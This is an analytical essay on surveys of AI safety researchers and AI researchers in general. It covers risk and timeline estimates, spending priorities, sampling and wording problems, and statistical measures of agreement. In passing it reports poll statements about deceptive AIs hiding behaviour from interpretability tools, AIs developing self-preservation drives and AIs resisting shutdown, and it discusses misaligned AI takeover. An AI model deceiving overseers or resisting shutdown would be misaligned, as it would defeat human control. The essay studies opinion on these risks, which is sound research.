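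Suppose someone gives extinction a 5 per cent chance, a hostile AI takeover 10 per cent, and a permanent handover of power by humans to AI systems that carry on human values 25 per cent. They would answer 15 per cent if they left out the handover and 40 per cent if they included it. Both answers fall within the middle half of the Summit results, so two people with identical expectations could appear to disagree as much as typical attendees did. Surveys of AI researchers in general have used a tighter phrase, which *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) quotes as "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The words "similarly" and "severe" would probably rule out a benign handover.

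The timeline question was much more precise. The organisers defined AGI as AI that can fully automate more than 90 per cent of the roles in the 2025 economy, and told respondents to consider feasibility rather than adoption. Some respondents pointed out that this includes manual work such as construction, and one would have given a date one to three years earlier if the question had covered only computer jobs. Seventy-three per cent of respondents put the chance of AGI by 2035 at 50 per cent or more, and 22 per cent did so for 2030.

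The middle half of the answers for an even chance spans only five years. This is fairly close agreement, but it doesn't mean that anyone was sure of the date. One commenter objected that such a narrow range understated the uncertainty, and cited forecasts by Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*. In January 2026, Kokotajlo's central 80 per cent range for the arrival of superintelligence ran from 2027 to 2195, and Lifland's from 2028 to 2165. Another commenter replied that each of those ranges describes one person's uncertainty, whereas the Summit figures describe how far apart many people's best guesses are.

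Attendees who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher risk estimates, but the correlation between expected year and risk was weak (−0.25), so an attendee's timeline would have been little help in predicting their risk estimate. With 59 people, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −0.48 to just above zero.

The organisers also asked whether the community tackling existential risks should, "on the current margin", direct more or fewer resources to various problems. The scale ran from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). AI-enabled human takeover, in which people use AI to seize power and perhaps set up a permanent authoritarian state, had the highest mean, +0.78, and 43 of the 59 wanted more or much more resources directed to it. Work on "better futures", which aims to improve the long-term future beyond mere survival, averaged +0.51.

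Respondents averaged −0.14 on whether to spend more or less on misaligned AI takeover, the problem many people associate with the field. Those who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards spending more, while those who expected it later leaned substantially towards spending less.

The second group may still have thought misaligned AI important, because the question was about where the next dollar should go. One respondent explained that all the problems were extremely important and that their answers reflected which seemed most neglected. A commenter who had doubts about the whole survey also found this question confusing. He guessed that some attendees wanted every budget to grow, while others assumed a fixed total and so had to mark something down, which would produce negative scores even for problems they considered urgent.

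The answers about sub-fields need similar caution. Respondents could pick up to three of 14 sub-fields that they thought most needed significantly more resources. Advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy and relations between China and the United States were chosen most often. Only 15 per cent chose technical AI safety research, which ranked tenth.

The organisers' summary also listed areas of "broad consensus", such as the view that a lack of talent rather than funding holds the field back. They took these from memos that attendees wrote for the event, but did not publish how many attendees agreed. The list may describe the memos accurately, but it is much weaker evidence of agreement than the survey answers.

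### The dispute over who was invited and what they had read

The first commenter under the published results objected that the guest list favoured people with a particular outlook, which he associated with effective altruism and two shared workplaces, Constellation in Berkeley and Trajan House in Oxford. He guessed that this cluster represented about 30 per cent of thinking on existential risk and AI safety. He also thought that the pre-reading had influenced the answers, because it included memos by prominent people urging more attention to AI-enabled human takeover. In his view, the organisers had invited people partly for their ideas, given them memos arguing for those ideas, and then presented their answers as what leaders in AI safety think.

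One of the organisers accepted that an event about existential risk would select for certain views, but thought the memos had less effect than the critic implied. The organisers had highlighted some memos at first, but soon ranked them by attendees' votes. Memos about the risks of aligned AI did well in the voting, while some that the organisers had promoted did less well. Many attendees had probably thought about these questions beforehand, or had answered before they read anything, though the organiser didn't have full data on the timing.

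Another commenter replied that this missed the point about selection. He listed five groups that care about existential risk but don't belong to the cluster: MIRI, the Pause AI movement, academic machine learning, people at Anthropic, and researchers who study how many AI systems and institutions interact. An attendee estimated that about two and a half of the five had been decently represented. The commenter thought a better test was whether the organisers had invited each group's sharpest critics of the majority view, and he expected a middling result.

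The two complaints affect different findings. Pre-reading could have raised the score for AI-enabled takeover, but memos on that subject seem unlikely to have changed when people expected AGI. If the organisers have timestamps, they could compare answers given before the memos appeared with later ones. The attendees' votes for the memos suggest that many of them found the arguments convincing. But the voters were the same invited people, so the votes can't be used to settle the complaint about invitations.

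There is some evidence that people outside this guest list also worry about concentrated power. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), 272 AI experts from many backgrounds rated 24 risks, and the centralisation of power ranked among the five most severe. However, they judged the severity of harm over five years, not where the existential-risk community should direct additional funding.

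### A small panel beside an open poll

A survey can check whether a hand-picked group is typical by putting the same statements to a wider group. Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML), an organisation that wants AI systems to have compassion for all sentient beings, did this in the summer of 2026. Fourteen named researchers privately rated 14 statements from −5 (strongly disagree) to +5 (strongly agree). CaML then opened the same statements, plus a fifteenth, to anyone on the Effective Altruism Forum, and advertised them on LessWrong and the blog Astral Codex Ten. CaML's *What is the alignment community thinking* reports 1,444 votes, about 96 per statement.

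The panel and the open poll differed most on s-risks, which are risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. The panel leaned towards the view that additional work on s-risks matters more than additional work on existential risks (+1.2), while the open poll leaned the other way (−1.2). But the panel's answers had a standard deviation of 3.2, slightly more than if they had been spread evenly along the scale. If the 14 panel members had been a random sample, the 95 per cent confidence interval for their mean would have run from about −0.6 to +3, so the panel as a whole had no clear view.

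The panel was far from a random sample. Howie Lempel, commenting on the results, counted about five members who worked mainly on animal welfare or digital sentience, one who worked on risks of astronomical suffering (s-risks) and at least one more with similar interests. He doubted that anyone would say nearly half of core alignment researchers had such interests. CaML agreed, and the Effective Altruism Forum version of the report now describes most of the panel as focused on s-risks. The panel's answers on suffering are therefore a poor guide to the views of alignment researchers in general, and the open poll doesn't check whether respondents work in the field.

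The two groups also differed on a technical question. In the open poll, 84 per cent agreed that "Deceptive AIs will be able to hide unwanted behaviours from mechanistic interpretability tools", which reverse-engineer a model's internal computations. The panel was divided, with a mean of +0.4 and a standard deviation of 2.6. Some panellists said it would depend on details such as how hard developers trained against the tools. Lempel's objection matters less here, because an interest in animal welfare has no obvious bearing on how well a deceptive model can hide its behaviour.

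The polls are perhaps most useful for showing that people can give the same answer to a short statement for different reasons. For *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies*, Brazilek, Tidmarsh and Woodward (2026) asked in an earlier round whether "Robust alignment requires alignment-relevant intervention during pretraining", the first and largest stage of a model's training. One participant neither agreed nor disagreed because he thought robust alignment should work with or without such an intervention. Tidmarsh suggested this view amounted to strong disagreement. Another participant expected no current approach to work. Brazilek explained that "disagree" was meant to cover both people who think later training is enough and people who think the field needs a new paradigm. The first group may be quite optimistic and the second is very pessimistic, so a large "disagree" vote would not have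 been evidence of a shared belief.

People can also give different answers while holding compatible beliefs. The statement "Non-human suffering is neglected by the AI safety community" divided the open poll more than any other, with a standard deviation of 3.1. CaML noticed that people who agreed tended to compare the attention given to such suffering with its moral importance, while people who disagreed compared it with the attention ordinary people give it. Someone could believe both that the field pays more attention to it than the public does and that the field pays it far too little.

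CaML's *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies II*, the July round, added footnotes defining some terms. One commenter still couldn't answer, because his view on many statements would range from strong disagreement to strong agreement depending on the definitions. He recommended making questions precise enough for the forecasting site Metaculus. CaML replied that adding clarification might make the polls less accessible.

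### Priorities for technical research

Surveys about research priorities can use more concrete questions, but they need answers from specialists, who are scarce. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), divided technical work on AI reliability and security into 105 areas. The study invited 515 researchers, mainly people who had written the key papers in each area, and 53 (about 10 per cent) answered between December 2024 and March 2025.

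Respondents rated areas in their own fields from 1 to 5 on two statements. The importance statement was that solving an area's core problems "would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm", which meant more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage. The tractability statement was that an extra $10 million over two years would lead to "significant, measurable advancements". The researchers multiplied the two average ratings to get a "promise" score with a maximum of 25.

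Forecasting which new abilities will emerge as models grow ranked first, with a score of 21.25, but only three people rated its importance and four its tractability. If one of the three had rated its importance 3 instead of 5, the score would have fallen to about 18.4 and the area to sixth place. The broad pattern is more reliable than the order. Evaluations of dangerous capabilities filled much of the top ten, while the theory of why machine learning works was at the bottom. Berg and colleagues found a similar pattern a year earlier.

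O'Brien and colleagues also published the variance of the ratings, which shows where specialists disagreed. The sixteen people who rated work on detecting hidden capabilities were nearly unanimous, with variances of 0.38 for importance and 0.20 for tractability. The twelve who rated work on building verifiable and robust AI architectures were deeply divided, with variances of 2.63 and 2.97. The variance on this scale can't go much above 4, even if half the raters choose each end.

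A single survey item on "interpretability" would have missed a difference in how much raters agreed about its parts. They largely agreed about the importance of validating and applying interpretability methods (variance 0.55, average 4.38), but disagreed sharply about feature and circuit analysis, which tries to identify the individual components of a model's computations (variance 2.95, average 3.43).

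Respondents chose which categories to rate, so the scores reflect what people think of their own specialities. An area could score well because its few practitioners are enthusiastic, even if everyone else considers it unpromising. O'Brien and colleagues also dropped 29 areas that had two or fewer ratings on either statement, including every area under fairness, ethics, privacy and accountability. A policymaker could easily mistake their absence from the ranking for a sign that the experts thought them unimportant. Policymakers are part of the intended audience, as IAPS cited the survey in its recommendations for the US government's 2025 plan for AI research.

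### Where answers converge and where they spread

On causal questions, respondents agree most closely about dates. Summit attendees' estimates of the year by which AGI has a 50 per cent chance of arriving cluster in the early 2030s. Worried people are more likely to enter the field, which probably contributed to this agreement, but it should also have narrowed their risk estimates, which still vary widely. Different interpretations of "disempowerment" account for some of that variation, but they could hardly explain why one person answered 5 per cent and another 95. Clarke and colleagues' results from 2020 suggest that researchers also disagreed about how a catastrophe would happen. The later surveys didn't include that question, so researchers' views may have changed since.

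Values are harder to assess because few of the questions isolate them. Berg and colleagues included a standard questionnaire on moral attitudes, in which respondents scored low on traditionalism and high on compassion but varied widely on liberty, meaning individual freedom from government control. In CaML's open poll, 89 per cent agreed that compassion should be among the characteristics that alignment promotes. That statement is so general that some people who agree with it may still disagree about whether animals or digital minds should count. None of these surveys included a question about a direct trade-off, such as how long a delay in advanced AI respondents would accept for a given reduction in risk.

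In 2024, over 60 per cent of Berg and colleagues' respondents agreed with the statement "I currently support pausing or dramatically slowing AI development". The statement combines two policies, and the respondents were volunteers from one forum. Berg and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict these answers from personality and moral scores, and the liberty score was the most useful single input. Some of the disagreement about a pause may therefore come from differences in values, which more evidence about AI wouldn't necessarily resolve.

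The Summit organisers asked about spending rather than regulation. One attendee wrote that a slowdown, pause or moratorium should have been a separate category and deserved "much more", but there are no figures for how many of the other 58 agreed.

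## Surveys of AI researchers in general

A belief distinguishes AI safety researchers only if other people hold it less often. In May 2023 the non-profit Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Pollsters put the same wording to 1,001 American voters that July, and 70 per cent agreed, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Even if every AI safety researcher agreed, that would hardly distinguish them from the public. Other AI researchers are a more useful comparison, because they also know the technology but haven't chosen to work on its dangers.

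### What worries most AI researchers

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest survey of AI researchers, run from University College London (UCL). The team collected 43,325 papers posted on the preprint site arXiv between January 2020 and February 2024. These had 165,226 authors, and the team emailed 99,516 of them, chosen at random. The questionnaire was open for a month in the summer of 2024, well over a year before the paper appeared.

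The team reports a response rate of 7.6 per cent, based on the 7,595 people who started the survey. It analysed answers from 4,260 people, or 4.3 per cent of those invited. About 77 per cent of them worked in universities or research organisations, and the questionnaire was only in English.

O'Donovan and colleagues asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted 3,718 written answers by hand into 51 categories. The most common worry was malicious use (10.6 per cent), followed by misuse (9.9), misinformation (8.8) and the impact on jobs (7.1). Only 3.4 per cent of answers mentioned existential risk. The team concluded that researchers mostly see AI as a "normal technology", in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense, and that their worries are more ordinary than the public debate suggests.

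The low figure for existential risk depends partly on how the team drew the categories. Alignment and control (4.0 per cent), advanced AI (2.0) and disempowerment (1.0) were counted separately. Adding them to existential risk gives 10.4 per cent, about the same as malicious use, though the true total may be a little lower because one answer could go into as many as three categories. Karanam acknowledges in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that subjective judgement shaped the coding, which she mostly did herself.

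A person's greatest worry also says little about their other beliefs. Someone who thinks AI has a 5 per cent chance of causing human extinction, and is certain that it is spreading misinformation today, could easily write "misinformation". The survey does show that few researchers put extinction first. But it is weaker evidence that they expect AI to remain a normal technology, especially as 51 per cent agreed that AGI is inevitable and only 24 per cent disagreed. (The team left "AGI" undefined.)

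Questions about whether AI's benefits outweigh its risks have a similar problem, because someone who thinks they do may still think AI could end very badly. In the UCL survey, 87 per cent thought the benefits outweighed or balanced the risks, compared with 57 per cent of the British public in an official survey. But O'Donovan and colleagues also cite a survey by Bao and colleagues in which 41 per cent of AI scientists saw both high risks and high benefits.

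O'Donovan and colleagues compared answers by gender, employer and several attitudes, but not by whether respondents worked on AI safety. Safety researchers would presumably mention existential risk much more often than 3.4 per cent of the time, but the survey can't confirm this.

### How wording changes the answers

Katja Grace has run four rounds of another large survey for AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the October 2023 round, which was answered by 2,778 people who had published at six leading AI venues. A further round took place in 2024, but AI Impacts' 2025 *FAQ* still lists its results as "coming soon". The 2023 answers are too old to represent what AI researchers think now, but they are still very useful for showing how much a question's wording affects the answers.

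Grace and colleagues asked two randomly chosen groups different versions of a question about human-level AI. One group estimated when unaided machines would be able to "accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The other estimated when machines would be able to carry out every occupation better and more cheaply. In the combined forecast, there was an even chance that machines would be able to do this for all tasks by 2047 and for all occupations by 2116.

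This gap of 69 years is hard to justify, since an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. A machine that could do every task better and more cheaply than a person could presumably do every job. The 2016 and 2022 rounds also had gaps of more than sixty years, so it isn't a fluke. Grace and colleagues don't know what causes it, but they point out two other differences between the versions. Only people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations followed questions about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, which may have made people think of practical obstacles.

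A smaller change, to how respondents gave their forecasts, also had a large effect. Some respondents estimated how many years it would take for human-level AI to have a 10, 50 or 90 per cent chance of being feasible. Others estimated the probability that it would be feasible within fixed periods, such as 10 or 20 years. For the automation of all tasks, the forecast 50 per cent chance was 17 years away with the first format and 34 years away with the second.

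These effects make it risky to compare forecasts from different surveys. Attendees at the 2026 Summit on Existential Security gave a median year of 2033 for an even chance of AGI, 14 years earlier than the general researchers' forecast of 2047. But the Summit organisers asked about more than 90 per cent of roles rather than every task, and they asked more than two years later. The general researchers' forecast became 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, even though Grace and colleagues asked the same question both times. The 14-year gap could therefore come entirely from wording and date, rather than from a difference between AI safety leaders and other researchers.

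Risk estimates were steadier, but not perfectly consistent. One group estimated the chance that AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, and their median answer was 5 per cent. Another group estimated the chance that this would happen because humans couldn't control AI, and their median answer was 10 per cent. The second outcome is a special case of the first, so it can't be more likely.

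The two groups' answers differed less than their medians did. In the first group, 47 per cent answered 10 per cent or more, compared with 51 per cent in the second. People tend to give round numbers, so a few higher answers can double the median.

### Whether the people who answered were typical

The response rate for the 2023 survey was 15 per cent. Grace and colleagues tried to keep people's opinions from affecting who took part by offering each person $50, sending several reminders, and saying in the invitation only that the survey was about the future of AI progress. About 95 per cent of those who answered any questions reached the end, which means few can have quit in protest at the questions about extinction.

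They also looked up public information on 369 people who had answered and 589 who hadn't. Industry researchers were 61 per cent as common among respondents as among non-respondents. Women were 66 per cent as common, and people with at least 1,000 citations were also less likely to take part. The shortage of industry researchers probably didn't change the risk estimate much, because the academics and industry researchers who answered gave the same median estimate, 5 per cent. But comparing jobs and citations can't show whether more worried people were more likely to answer than less worried people with the same job.

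To check whether a large number of committed safety advocates had skewed the result, AI Impacts looked at respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median probability for extinction or severe disempowerment was also 5 per cent, which is good evidence against that explanation. People who had thought about the subject a lot gave a somewhat higher median, 9 per cent, though they may have thought about it because they were already worried.

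Sceptics could still have chosen not to respond. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), declined to take part after reading the questions. He objected that many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk" perspective, as Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* recounts. AI Impacts mentions a tiny informal poll suggesting that people like him might make up about a tenth of non-respondents, but doubts that the share is that high.

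On the question that everyone received, about how good or bad the long-run effects of human-level AI would be, 42 per cent of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome less than a 5 per cent chance. Suppose a tenth of non-respondents, AI Impacts' own worst guess, were objectors who would all have put the chance below 5 per cent, and the rest resembled the people who answered. The share below 5 per cent would rise to 47 per cent, and the published median would stay at 5 per cent. The median would fall below 5 per cent if objectors made up more than about 16 per cent of non-respondents, which is not far above AI Impacts' guess.

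The bias could also be in the opposite direction for some questions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that expert surveys may include too many people who are optimistic about the field's potential.

### One risk question across general and safety samples

In a 2019 survey, Baobao Zhang and colleagues asked almost the same question about long-run effects. They invited 2,652 authors from two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and 524 took part. The table shows their result beside the later ones.

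| Survey | Date | Sampling frame | Outcome | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 2019 | Authors at two conferences | Human-level AI has extremely bad effects, "e.g., human extinction" | 2% |
| Grace and colleagues | October 2023 | Authors at six venues | The same | 5% |
| Grace and colleagues | October 2023 | Authors at six venues | AI causes extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | 5% |
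| Bensinger | 2021 | People working on long-term AI risk | The future is "drastically less" valuable because AI doesn't do what its deployers intended | 30% |
| Summit survey | February 2026 | Invited leaders in existential risk and AI safety | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause | 25% |

The medians for AI safety researchers are at least five times as high as those for AI researchers in general, but part of this difference comes from wording. The questions for AI safety researchers can also cover outcomes milder than extinction or severe disempowerment, which should have raised their answers. The Summit question has a deadline of 2100, which should have lowered the answers to it and partly offset this effect.

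When a survey was run might matter too, although general researchers' median estimate of the chance of extremely bad outcomes was 5 per cent in 2016, 2022 and 2023, even as their timelines changed. Opinion may have shifted since. In October 2023, 35 per cent of the AI Impacts respondents said that slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favour slowing or stopping frontier development. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) found that 33 per cent of AI practitioners had a favourable view of AI's long-term impact, compared with 56 per cent of the experts surveyed for a 2025 Pew Research Center report.

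These pairs of surveys used different samples, and the first pair asked quite different questions, so they don't establish a trend. But if other researchers have become more worried, the table may overstate the current gap. Most of the alignment researchers Berg and colleagues surveyed in 2024 supported slowing AI, but that view may no longer distinguish them as much from other researchers.

Differences in wording and date probably don't explain the whole gap in risk estimates. Across the versions of the question that Grace and colleagues tested, the median ranged only from 5 to 10 per cent, well below 25. Much of the rest is likely a real difference in belief, which is unsurprising because concern about AI risk is one reason people enter the safety field. A cleaner test would give both groups the same statements at the same time.

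### Identical statements for both groups

Field did this on a small scale. He emailed 1,090 people, mostly NeurIPS authors, along with about 100 doctoral students and some of his LinkedIn contacts. About 10 per cent replied. Most of the AI safety researchers who responded came from one fellowship in Cambridge, ERA:AI, which also funded the study. Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and the averages differed much more on some statements than on others.

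| Statement (shortened) | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
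| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

The column for safety researchers seems to describe only seven people, since every average in it is a multiple of one seventh. If their answers varied as much as everyone else's, each average would have a standard error of about 0.4 or 0.5. The gaps on turning AIs off and on whether the risks are overstated, which are about 1.4 points or more, would then be large enough to be meaningful. The gap on self-preservation is less than 0.4 and could easily be chance. Seven people, mostly from one programme, also can't represent the field.

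Academics and industry researchers averaged nearly 4 on whether technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so agreeing with that statement doesn't show that someone is a safety researcher. Similarly, 70 per cent of respondents to the AI Impacts survey said that society should give AI safety research a higher priority.

Safety researchers seem to differ more from the other groups in their beliefs about existing methods. Field found that the safety researchers leaned towards thinking that these methods can produce AGI, while the other groups leaned against it. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a separate survey of 475 AAAI members, 76 per cent of whom thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to lead to AGI. The AAAI survey gives no figure for AI safety researchers, but it supports Field's finding about the other groups.

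Field also describes two worldviews. People who see AI as a "controllable tool" tend to think that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that we can switch them off and that the risks are overstated. People who see AI as an "uncontrollable agent" expect AIs to develop drives for self-preservation and think researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. The "controllable tool" group also tended to want AGI sooner.

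Field found these worldviews by correlating the answers to each pair of questions. He then drew a network linking two beliefs if their correlation was at least 0.25 and statistically significant. This method groups statements, whereas a clustering method would group respondents. A correlation of 0.25 is weak, because one answer then accounts for only about 6 per cent of the variation in the other.

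Many respondents must fall between the two worldviews. Forty-three per cent agreed that catastrophic risks are generally overstated, and 77 per cent (78 in Field's abstract) agreed that researchers should be concerned about them, so at least 20 per cent must have agreed with both. The two views are compatible, since someone can think a danger is exaggerated and still want specialists to take it seriously.

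### Two readings of unfamiliarity

At least 37 per cent of the experts in Field's survey had heard of instrumental convergence (different goals leading to the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation), although Field gives the figure as 21 per cent in his abstract. In his detailed results, 21 per cent is the share who knew the idea well or fairly well. Another 63 per cent had never heard of it or had only heard the name, which leaves about 16 per cent who knew a little about it.

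Field thinks that much scepticism about AI safety comes from a lack of relevant knowledge. For example, someone may believe that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI because they have never heard the argument that a capable system would have a reason to prevent this. His respondents' answers fit this view. Of those who knew about scalable oversight (ways to supervise AI systems more capable than humans), 15 per cent agreed that we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41 per cent of those less familiar with it.

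Another reading is that "instrumental convergence" and "scalable oversight" are one school's terms, and that people learn them because they already find its outlook plausible. Karanam says the language of existential risk grew out of a "niche, Silicon Valley ideology", though she adds that it now seems to have spread. The correlation doesn't show which reading is right. People who can explain herd immunity are presumably more likely to support vaccination, and those who can explain a trine are more likely to believe in astrology, but only the vaccine sceptics are missing something important.

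Some of Field's other results support the second reading, at least for the terms themselves. Fifty-one per cent of respondents agreed that advanced AIs would develop drives for self-preservation and control, so at least 14 per cent accepted something close to instrumental convergence while barely knowing the term. Many respondents were also unfamiliar with specialised terms from outside AI safety. Forty-three per cent had little or no familiarity with empirical risk minimisation, a basic idea in machine learning theory, and the safety researchers tended to know less than others about such topics.

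Field also gave each respondent one of four short texts, including an explanation of the alignment problem by Stuart Russell, and then repeated the nine statements. Opinions barely changed, which is weak evidence that ignorance of the arguments is not the main cause of scepticism. The texts took under five minutes to read, and only 87 people got past this stage. With about 22 readers per text, a modest change of mind would have been very hard to detect.

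Many AI researchers would reverse Field's explanation. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 55 per cent of respondents said that people's concerns about future AI risks came "almost entirely" or "to a large extent" from misunderstanding AI research.

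## How answers are turned into a measure of agreement

Surveys usually summarise a group's answers with a mean or a median, but neither measures how much the group agrees. Suppose 60 researchers rate a statement from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). The mean and the median are both 0 if all 60 answer 0, but also if 30 answer −2 and 30 answer +2.

### Measures of spread

The variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, distinguishes the two cases. It is 0 when everyone answers 0. When the group splits evenly between the ends of the scale, everyone is 2 points from the mean, so the variance is 2² = 4, the highest possible on this scale.

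The interquartile range is the width of the middle half of the answers. It is in the question's own units, which makes it easier to interpret than the variance, and a few extreme answers don't affect it. But it can hide a sizeable minority. If 46 researchers answer 0, 7 choose the lowest option and 7 choose the highest, the interquartile range is 0, even though almost a quarter of the group hold the strongest possible views.

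Both measures also treat the step from "neutral" to "agree" as equal to the step from "agree" to "strongly agree", though respondents may not see the steps as equal. Van Der Eijk (2001), in *Measuring Agreement in Ordered Rating Scales*, proposed an index, A, that uses only the order of the categories. It is 1 when everyone chooses the same category, 0 when the answers are evenly spread across the categories, and −1 when half the group chooses the lowest category and half the highest.

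*An Introduction to the R Package Agrmt* (Ruedin, 2023) explains how to calculate A. We draw the answers as a bar chart and cut it into horizontal layers. A layer that fills *s* neighbouring categories out of *k* scores 1 − (*s* − 1)/(*k* − 1). Suppose the counts for the 60 answers, from −2 to +2, are 4, 4, 12, 28 and 12. The bottom layer has 4 answers in each of the five categories, 20 in all, and scores 0. The next layer has 8 answers at each of 0, +1 and +2, 24 in all, and scores 0.5. The last 16 answers are all at +1 and score 1. A is the average of these scores, weighted by the number of answers in each layer, which is (20 × 0 + 24 × 0.5 + 16 × 1)/60 = 0.47. Layers with gaps between the filled categories get lower scores, so A can be negative.

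| Number of answers at −2, −1, 0, +1, +2 | Mean | Variance | Interquartile range | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 60, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 4, 4, 12, 28, 12 | 0.67 | 1.16 | 1 | 0.47 |
| 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 30, 0, 0, 0, 30 | 0 | 4 | 4 | −1 |

When specialists rated verifiable AI architectures on a five-point scale for O'Brien and colleagues, both variances were well above 2, the variance of an even spread. The raters must therefore have leaned towards opposite ends of the scale.

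### Disagreement between people and uncertainty within one person

A group can agree closely about something that every member finds very uncertain. Suppose five forecasters give 2031, 2032, 2033, 2034 and 2035 as their average expected dates for AGI, and each forecast has a standard deviation of 15 years. In another group, half the forecasters expect AGI around 2030 and half around 2060, each with a standard deviation of only 2 years. If we pool all the forecasts in a group, the variance has two parts:

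total variance = variance of people's average dates + average variance of their individual forecasts

For the five uncertain forecasters this is 2 + 225 = 227, and for the divided group it is 225 + 4 = 229. The pooled forecasts have almost the same spread, about 15 years, but nearly all of it comes from uncertainty in the first group and from disagreement in the second.

A survey that asks only for a best guess measures how much respondents disagree, but not how uncertain each of them is. Medians can therefore be close, as the Summit's were, even when individual forecasts are very wide. A government that mistook close medians for confidence would prepare for far too few possible dates.

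Agreement scales can blur the same distinction. In its July polls, CaML told respondents to treat their percentage of agreement as their credence, or how probable they thought the statement was. On that reading, 60 answers in the middle would mean that 60 people were all unsure and agreed perfectly. But CaML later acknowledged that it couldn't distinguish people who had no idea from well-informed people with a middling credence, and some unsure respondents may have skipped the question. A separate confidence rating, like the one Clarke and colleagues used, would have helped.

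### The cultural consensus model

Measures of spread deal with one question at a time, so they can't show whether the same people dissent on every question. The cultural consensus model uses the whole pattern of answers. Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986) developed it in *Culture as Consensus* for anthropologists, who often have to learn about a society's beliefs without knowing the right answers or which informants know them. The idea is that people who know the answers will agree with one another, while people who are guessing will agree only by chance.

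The model assumes that one answer key applies to everyone, that people answer independently, and that each person has the same competence on every question. Competence, *D*, is the probability that someone knows the group's answer and doesn't have to guess. For yes/no questions, the analysis has five steps:

1. For every pair of respondents, calculate *m*, the share of questions on which their answers match.
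2. Correct for guessing. Two people who guess at random will still match half the time, so the corrected rate is 2*m* − 1, which is 0 for pure chance and 1 for a perfect match.
3. Find one competence for each person, such that multiplying any two people's competences gives their corrected match rate as nearly as possible.
4. Check that a single set of competences explains the pattern.
5. Estimate the answer key, giving more weight to the answers of people with higher competence.

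The correction works because two people always match when both know the answer, which happens with probability *D*₁ × *D*₂. Otherwise at least one of them is guessing, and they match half the time. So *m* = *D*₁*D*₂ + (1 − *D*₁*D*₂)/2, which rearranges to *D*₁*D*₂ = 2*m* − 1.

Six people form 15 pairs, which gives 15 equations for only six competences, so real answers may not fit them all. Analysts judge the fit by breaking the pattern into independent sets of scores, called factors. Each factor's eigenvalue measures how much of the pattern it accounts for. Romney and colleagues require the first eigenvalue to be several times the second, and all of the first factor's scores to be positive. A common rule of thumb for the first requirement is a ratio of at least three.

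Suppose six researchers answer 100 yes/no statements about AI, and each pair matches on 82. Corrected for chance, the match rate is 2 × 0.82 − 1 = 0.64, which fits exactly if everyone has a competence of 0.8, since 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Then suppose the six are two camps of three. Pairs within a camp still match on 82 statements, but pairs from different camps match on only 50, the number expected by chance.

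| | One group of six | Two camps of three |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected match rate within a camp | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Corrected match rate between camps | – | 0 |
| First eigenvalue | 3.84 | 1.92 |
| Second eigenvalue | 0 | 1.92 |

No single set of competences can fit the two camps. Within a camp the competences must multiply to 0.64, but across camps they must multiply to 0. The eigenvalues are equal, so the analyst would reject the idea of one shared key. (For these figures, each person's squared competence fills the diagonal of the table of matches. With real answers, chance variation would keep the second eigenvalue above zero even in a united group.)

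Romney and colleagues found both patterns in one Guatemalan town. When 24 people classified 27 diseases as contagious or not, the first factor accounted for 69 per cent of the variance and the second for 8 per cent. When 23 people classified the same diseases by whether they needed hot or cold remedies, the two factors accounted for 23 and 20 per cent, and 11 people had negative scores. The townspeople shared beliefs about contagion but not about remedies. AI safety researchers might likewise share beliefs about how AI could cause a catastrophe but not about policy, so analysing the two subjects separately would be sensible.

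The method can also work with few people, which is useful in a small field. According to Romney and colleagues, if average competence is 0.7, nine people are enough to give each yes/no question at least a 95 per cent chance of a correct answer at 99 per cent confidence. But "correct" only means that the answer matches the answer key of the group those people come from, so a survey of nine colleagues from one office might measure that office's beliefs very precisely while revealing very little about the field's.

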